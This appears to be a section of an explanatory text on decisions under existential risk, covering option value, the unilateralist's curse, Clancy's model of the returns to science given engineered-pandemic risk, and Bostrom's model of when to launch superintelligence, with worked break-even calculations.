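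Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same objection, although they favour reducing extinction risk for other reasons. They consider the option of not settling space. To use it, later generations would need good enough values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and the will to give up its economic rewards. They would also have to stop every group that wanted to go ahead. Failing at any one of these could lose the option. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option adds 0.07.

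The objection, as stated in the title of a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that "the option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed". The very worst futures are probably those controlled by cruel or indifferent agents, who have no wish to correct anything. The share of bad futures that people correct can therefore overstate how much harm they prevent. Suppose half the bad futures in the example are worth −50 and half are worth −350, which still averages −200. Even if people corrected all the milder ones, survival would be worth 60 − 0.2 × 350, or −10. To break even, they would also have to correct one in seven of the worst ones.

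Having options can also make things worse. Rozendal thinks the ability to end humanity could let a small group do so even when the future looked very good. If people mistakenly ended 10% of the good futures in the example, they would have to correct 32.5% of the bad ones, rather than 25%, to break even. One commenter on the Forum post doubted that even careful reflection would be enough, because people might decide after long thought that harsh punishment is right, or that vast suffering is acceptable for the sake of vast happiness.

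The argument still has some force. The Forum post quotes Lukas Gloor, who thinks option value makes reducing extinction risk quite a bit more important from a suffering-focused perspective, though not overwhelmingly so. Even a wise and careful civilisation might still have some suffering to prevent, and later generations may discover considerations that change which risks matter most.

If people in bad futures can't correct them, one response is to make correction easier. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi suggest requiring governments to renew major treaties on space and digital minds periodically, so that early mistakes do not become permanent. They also suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. In the first example, with survival at 90%, an effort that let people correct one more bad future in every hundred would raise expected value by 0.72, while raising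 the chance of survival by one percentage point would lower it by 0.2.

### When anyone can act

So far, one decision-maker has chosen whether to act or wait. Often, however, several people could each take the same step, and it happens if any one of them acts. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and most did not. But Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

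Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate the *unilateralist's curse*. When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. A harmful act then becomes more likely as the group grows, even if every member is unbiased and wants what is best.

If each of N people has an independent probability e of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them acts is

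**1 − (1 − e)^N.**

If five people each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 41%, and with 20 people it is 88%. The chance is lower if people tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they rely on the same evidence. If they all made identical mistakes, it would stay at 10%.

The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an act. The most pessimistic member then decides, and five people with the same 10% error rate will block a good act 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

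The table compares the two problems with a majority vote. It assumes that an act is equally likely to gain or lose 100, and that each person judges it correctly 90% of the time.

| People | Anyone can act | Anyone can block | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 49.1 |
| 21 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 50.0 |

The first two columns are equal only because good and harmful acts are equally common and have equal stakes. If 90% of proposed acts are good, then with five people, letting anyone act is worth 86 and letting anyone block is worth 53. But if half of all acts are harmful and a harmful act loses 1,000, letting anyone act is worth −155, while letting anyone block is still worth 29.5. A veto therefore makes most sense where mistakes would do far more harm than missed opportunities.

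### How to avoid the curse

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position follow a *principle of conformity*, becoming less willing to act alone by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The first is to share evidence and arguments, so that the most optimistic person can discover a mistake before acting. This may be impossible if people don't know who else could act. It can also be dangerous when the disputed act is releasing information, such as a method for making a virus more infectious. And people may still disagree after sharing everything they know.

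The second is for each person to adjust their own estimate. Sensible bidders at an auction bid less than they think the item is worth, because the winner is usually the person who most overestimated its value. Someone who could act alone should likewise ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, because their decision makes a difference only in that case.

In the five-person example, that would mean one favourable judgement against four unfavourable ones. If all five people are equally reliable and good and harmful acts are equally common, the odds are 729 to one that the act is harmful. But if all five always held back for this reason, they would also miss acts they all thought good.

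A shared threshold avoids this. Bostrom and colleagues calculate one for a case where the true values of possible acts and the errors in people's estimates both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the curse in its original form affects only people who don't make such an adjustment. But few people can do the calculation in real cases, where they may not know how many others could act or how reliable anyone's judgement is.

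The third way is to defer to the group when deciding what to do, without changing one's own opinion. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias, though the decision would depend entirely on that person's judgement. Following existing laws or holding a majority vote is usually better. People who can't communicate can imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms, and early the next year participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming it.

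Holding a vote requires deciding who should take part. Two of the three governments able to cool the planet might favour doing so while nearly everyone else opposed it. Counting only those able to act can also bias the result towards acting, because people who thought an act harmful may never have acquired the means to do it.

The curse gives people who are pessimistic about humanity's future another reason not to try to cause human extinction, since anyone who tried would probably have an unusually bleak estimate of that future.

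### When deferring does harm

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history may not support their principle, since much progress began with people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the other officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials and followed the result, the papers would have stayed secret.

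They reply that we may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than their failures, and that a wider vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg. They add that if people were already too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have done some good by pushing them closer to the right amount of independence.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, takes the last point further. People already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of losing their jobs or going to prison, and a general principle of conformity would add to it. The essay's examples of people who did great good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. It recommends arguing about the specific harms of an act instead of appealing to a general rule.

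Not all of these examples fit the model, which assumes that everyone wants what is best for all. A commenter on the essay noted that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was weak evidence that a leak would do harm. Similarly, a donor who learns that others have turned down a project should ask why. Their refusal is a reason for caution if they studied the project and expected it to backfire, but not if they had run out of money.

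Another commenter proposed that people think independently but act together. A vote is most informative when people form their opinions separately, so pressure to agree can make group decisions worse even if it prevents some reckless acts.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society often manages the problem without anyone reasoning about it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, because later stages of development exist to catch dangerous drugs. Most new businesses fail, but society gains from letting people try ideas that the majority considers worthless. In such cases, an early veto would stop good ideas that later checks would let through.

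Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where those checks are missing. One case is a small chance of an extreme disaster, such as the escape of a flu virus that researchers have made more dangerous. Ordinary safety reviews were not designed for such risks, and evidence about them is so scarce that estimates vary widely. New technologies can pose the same problem because they often spread before anyone regulates them. In the 1920s, for example, governments had no effective way to control pollution, so nobody was likely to stop the sale of leaded petrol once it began.

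## Two decisions worked through: speeding up science and delaying superintelligence

A donor who funds better scientific institutions may bring forward new medicines, and new weapons as well. A government that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may make it safer, but in the meantime people will die of diseases that it could have cured. Both are decisions about timing, and each has a published model. The same six steps work for both:

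1. Name the alternative, which is what would happen without the effort.
2. List the outcomes, including bad ones that could follow a success.
3. State how the choice changes the probability of each outcome.
4. Value the outcomes in a single unit.
5. Find the inputs that would reverse the sign.
6. Ask what evidence could settle those inputs.

### An extra year of science

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, compares the world as it is with a hypothetical one in which science stops for a year. The comparison shows how much an extra year of science is worth, which a donor who could speed up science needs to know.

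The good outcomes are higher incomes and longer lives. Clancy estimates that an extra year of science raises everyone's income by 0.25% from then on. World life expectancy has been rising by about four months a year, and he attributes 56% of that rise to science. These benefits come late because a discovery takes about 74 years to reach the average person worldwide, including about 20 years to become a useful technology.

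The bad outcomes are deaths from engineered viruses and, at worst, human extinction. Clancy assumes that, from about 2038, small groups will be able to make viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He calls this period the "time of perils", a phrase he uses only for biological dangers. An extra year of science makes the period start a year earlier, so humanity spends one more year in it. The danger also reaches people much sooner than the benefits, because a pandemic can cross the world in weeks.

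Clancy adds a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of advanced AI, that past trends no longer apply. At that rate, present trends have a 74% chance of still holding when the danger begins in about 15 years, but only a 22% chance of holding when the benefits arrive. At 5% a year, these chances fall to 46% and 2%. Anyone who expects AI to transform the world soon should therefore expect much less from the slow benefits of today's science.

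### Counting deaths but not extinction

Clancy values a healthy year of life as much as a 1% rise in income for 200 people for a year. He illustrates the calculation with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. An extra year of science gives the child an extra chance d of being killed. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so two lives are lost. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit, and their lifetime welfare rises by about 0.13% from income and 0.26% from health. The extra year is worth having if 2d is less than 0.39%, or d is below about 0.2%.

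Clancy's full models give a break-even point of 0.15% or 0.13%. In the simpler model, better health makes the population grow faster permanently. In the other, which he prefers, the number of births is fixed and health gains slow over time.

Clancy estimates the actual danger using a forecasting tournament on existential risk. The forecasts come from up to 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 14 biosecurity experts. The two groups exchanged arguments before giving their final answers. He worked out the figures in the first two rows of the table from answers to related questions, since the tournament did not ask for them directly.

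| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of death per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance of human extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Good done by $1 of science, compared with giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 | 68 times as much | 48 times as much |

The last row uses Clancy's preferred model and leaves out extinction. With no time of perils, the figure would be 69. The experts' forecast equals an extra pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021 about every two and a half years, but it is less than a third of the break-even level. If extinction is impossible, faster science is clearly worthwhile under either forecast.

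### Adding extinction

Extinction would also destroy whatever value the future holds after the present era ends. Clancy measures that value in years of present world welfare, where one unit is the welfare of everyone now alive over one year. In his preferred model, the net gain from an extra year of science comes to about 0.03 of these units on the superforecasters' figures, or 11 days of world welfare. The expected loss is the yearly extinction risk multiplied by the value of the future, so the break-even value is roughly

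**net gain from the extra year / yearly extinction risk.**

Dividing 0.03 by 0.00016% gives a break-even value of about 19,000 years. If the future is worth more than the break-even value, the extra year of science does harm. On the experts' figures, the net gain is about 0.02 and the break-even value is only 95 years. The simpler model gives break-even values of about 91,000 and 472 years, respectively.

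Many people would value the future at more than 95 years, so on the experts' forecast they should not want science to go faster. On the superforecasters' forecast, the threshold is 19,000 years, which leaves more room for disagreement. Clancy calculates that someone who discounts future welfare at more than about 0.05% a year would value a future like the present at less than 19,000 years, and so would favour faster science.

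These values are averages over good and bad futures, so they depend on q, the probability that the future is good. Suppose a good future is worth 100,000 years of present welfare and a bad one is worth minus 100,000. Under the superforecasters' forecast, speeding up science does harm if q is above 59.5%. An optimist should be more cautious about science because they expect extinction to destroy more value, while someone who thinks the future is bad on balance has no such reason to slow it down.

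### Whether better science can pay for its own risk

A programme that improves scientific institutions might make science safer as well as faster. Clancy calculates that if such a programme brings the time of perils forward by a year, it must also cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% of its existing level to reduce the total risk of extinction. The figure follows from the 2% yearly chance that the present era ends. At that rate the time of perils lasts 50 years on average, so starting it a year early adds about a fiftieth to humanity's exposure. If the era had a 5% chance of ending each year, the programme would need to cut the risk by about 5%.

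Clancy estimates that a year of science reduces ordinary mortality by only 0.26%. If the programme reduced extinction risk by the same proportion, it would still increase total risk, though its other benefits could justify it. The break-even value of the future would rise by about 17%, to 22,000 years on the superforecasters' figures and 111 years on the experts'. If the reduction were more than 2%, no value of the future, however large, would count against the programme.

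### Which forecast to believe

The two groups' extinction forecasts differ by a factor of more than 140, and Clancy gives three reasons to prefer the lower one. First, participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. Among the superforecasters, the fifth who were best at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Second, the participants most worried about AI also rated natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts, 14 times as likely as the least worried did, which suggests general pessimism. Third, in a 2014 study, experts' forecasts of biological attacks over the next decade added up to between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, but apparently only one occurred.

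This evidence is thin. Someone can be good at predicting other people's opinions and still be wrong about pandemics, and we can infer little about the chance of extinction from a decade with one small attack. Nobody can score the extinction forecasts in the usual way, because no one would survive extinction to do it.

Two other possibilities could matter as much. The discoveries that make engineered pandemics possible may already be in print. Slowing science would then lose the benefits without delaying the danger. Faster science might also end the time of perils sooner, for instance through better vaccines. Research responds quickly to new threats. About 5% of scientific papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. The experts expect the yearly risk of a major engineered pandemic to fall by about 70% after 2050, although the forecasts do not show how much of that fall would come from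 science.

Clancy gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. If they are, he sees a 50% chance that new discoveries still matter to the danger and a 50% chance that faster science cannot shorten the period of danger. Multiplying the three gives about a 6% chance that speeding up science is a mistake. He is reluctant to use the 6% in a further calculation, and he thinks policymakers should pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

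A 6% chance of the experts' extinction risk adds about 0.0014% to the expected risk. If the other 94% adds nothing, the break-even value of the future is roughly 2,000 years, far below the superforecasters' 19,000. Most of the expected loss comes from the 6% case. But Clancy allows for an equally likely case in which the experts are right and faster science shortens the danger. Counting that benefit would raise the break-even value again.

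### Launching superintelligence now or never

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers the opposite choice, whether to hold a technology back. Bostrom stresses that holding superintelligence back is not safe, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

Bostrom's model counts only people alive now. This is surprising because he proposed the maxim "Minimize existential risk", which rests on the value of future generations. He says he is examining one moral perspective at a time and leaves future generations for later work. In an interview reported by Futurism, he said he was asking what would be best for "the currently existing human population".

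There are two outcomes in the simplest version. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. In terms of the break-even formula, G is 1,400, B is zero and the fallback X is 40, so success needs to be only about 3% likely.

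The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The calculation also treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

### How long to wait

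The more realistic choice is when to launch. During a delay, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, but people die who might have lived for centuries. Let m be the share of people who die each year before the launch, n the share who die each year after a successful one, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

**(m − n) / (m + r).**

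Bostrom sets m at 2.5% and n at 0.07%. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk falls to 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have lived to benefit.

The 2.5% comes from dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average. But only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day, because most people are not yet old. A short delay should be judged by how many people die during it, so the rate to use is 0.75%, and the launch should wait until the risk has fallen to 6%.

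The table shows the best delay when research cuts the risk by 10% a year. The first, third, fourth and fifth rows are Bostrom's results. Each of the last three adds an assumption to the row before it, starting from the 2.5% death rate.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die each year | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 0.75% of people die each year | 11 years | 20 years |
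| 2.5% die, and later years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also matter less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Changing the death rate makes more difference than any of Bostrom's other changes in the table. The second row somewhat overstates the delay, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If the rate had reached 1% by the time of the launch, the delay would be about nine years instead of 11, which is still far longer than eight months.

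The longest delays are best when the risk is high and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. Waiting achieves little if research makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast.

Bostrom expects research to go fastest once a powerful system exists and researchers can study it directly. He sums up the approach of building quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system is ready. If developers could build it immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for the same time, launching 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have been ready.

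Testing the system during the pause can lengthen or shorten the planned pause. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and cut the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk slightly.

The best date also varies from person to person. Old or seriously ill people may not survive a delay, and people with hard lives have less to lose from a failed launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to favour an earlier date.

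### Whether a pause would work as planned

So far, we have assumed that a delay always reduces the risk. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could fail to do so. Development might move to secret military projects or less careful countries. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Governments might build a repressive system to enforce the pause, or never lift it. An early pause that seemed pointless could also make people less willing to support a later one.

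Even a modest chance that a pause backfires can cancel its benefit. Suppose a year's pause would normally reduce the risk from 20% to 18%, but might start an arms race that raises it to 30%. If the chance of an arms race is one in six, the expected risk is still 20%, and people have died during the pause without any reduction in expected risk. Bostrom thinks a pause by a single leading developer would avoid many of these problems, but it could last only until a competitor caught up. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

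### The people the model leaves out

The main criticism is that human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that leaving out future generations largely decides the answer in advance. By the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim chance of living much longer. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

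We can add future generations to the choice between launching now and never launching. Suppose they are worth L years of life for each person now alive, whether or not a successful superintelligence exists, and that a failed launch destroys all of that value. Launching is then better only if the risk is below

**1,360 / (1,400 + L).**

The limit is 97% if L is zero, 57% if L is 1,000, 12% if L is 10,000 and 1.3% if L is 100,000. The limit would be higher if superintelligence also protected later generations from other disasters or gave them better lives.

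Counting future generations also changes the best delay. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the risk from AI against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. If the future is good and vast, individual deaths during a delay hardly affect the total, so m in the formula becomes the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Clancy puts this at about 0.08%, based on Toby Ord's estimates. If a successful launch removed that risk and research cut the AI risk by 10% a year, it would be best to launch once the AI risk had fallen to about 0.75%. Starting from 20%, that would take 31 years.

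But even when future generations count, it can be best to launch superintelligence before it is perfectly safe. If other causes of extinction posed a risk of 0.5% a year, the best time to launch would be after about 14 years, when the AI risk had fallen to 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent.

Bostrom replied to his critics that the interests of existing people are worth studying separately because they may be one part of a more complex moral view. He does not regard them as the whole of morality. He also argued that governments come closer to serving living citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever exist. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

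Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that the model leaves out much of what existing people want. They may want to live in a world they can understand, and they may want their children to be happy or the world to continue. Bostrom answered that although concern for children is a reason to wait, concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry. His answer doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which he accepted would need a separate analysis. If living people care a great deal about humanity continuing, L should be above zero even in a model that counts only their interests.

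### What would reverse each answer

Some of these inputs are easier to settle than others. Death rates are known, and tests on advanced systems can show whether safety research is making progress, though they may miss rare failures. Nobody can measure how much superintelligence would lengthen people's lives until it exists. Surveys can measure how much people care about future generations, but they can't settle how much people should care.

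| Decision | Input | Break-even point | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up science, ignoring extinction | Extra yearly chance of death from engineered pandemics | 0.13–0.15%; harmful above | Records of attacks and near-term forecasts |
| Speed up science, superforecasters' extinction risk | Value of the future in years of present world welfare | 19,000–91,000; harmful above | Arguments about how long and how good the future will be |
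| Speed up science, experts' extinction risk | The same | 95–472; harmful above | The same |
| Speed up science by a year, judged only by total extinction risk | Cut in yearly extinction risk | About 2%; helpful above | Studies of whether better institutions improve defences |
| Launch superintelligence now or never, existing people only | Risk of extinction from launching | 97% if people then live 1,400 years, 33% if 60; harmful above | Safety tests and progress in research on ageing |
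| The same choice, with future generations worth 10,000 years per living person | Risk of extinction from launching | 12%; harmful above | Safety tests; the value is partly a moral question |
| Delay a launch while research cuts the risk by 10% a year, existing people only | Current risk | 19% if 2.5% of people die each year, 6% if 0.75%; delay helps above | Death rates and measured progress in safety |
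| Pause for a year to cut the risk from 20% to 18%, ignoring deaths during the pause | Chance that the pause instead raises the risk to 30% | One in six; harmful above | Experience with shorter or narrower pauses |
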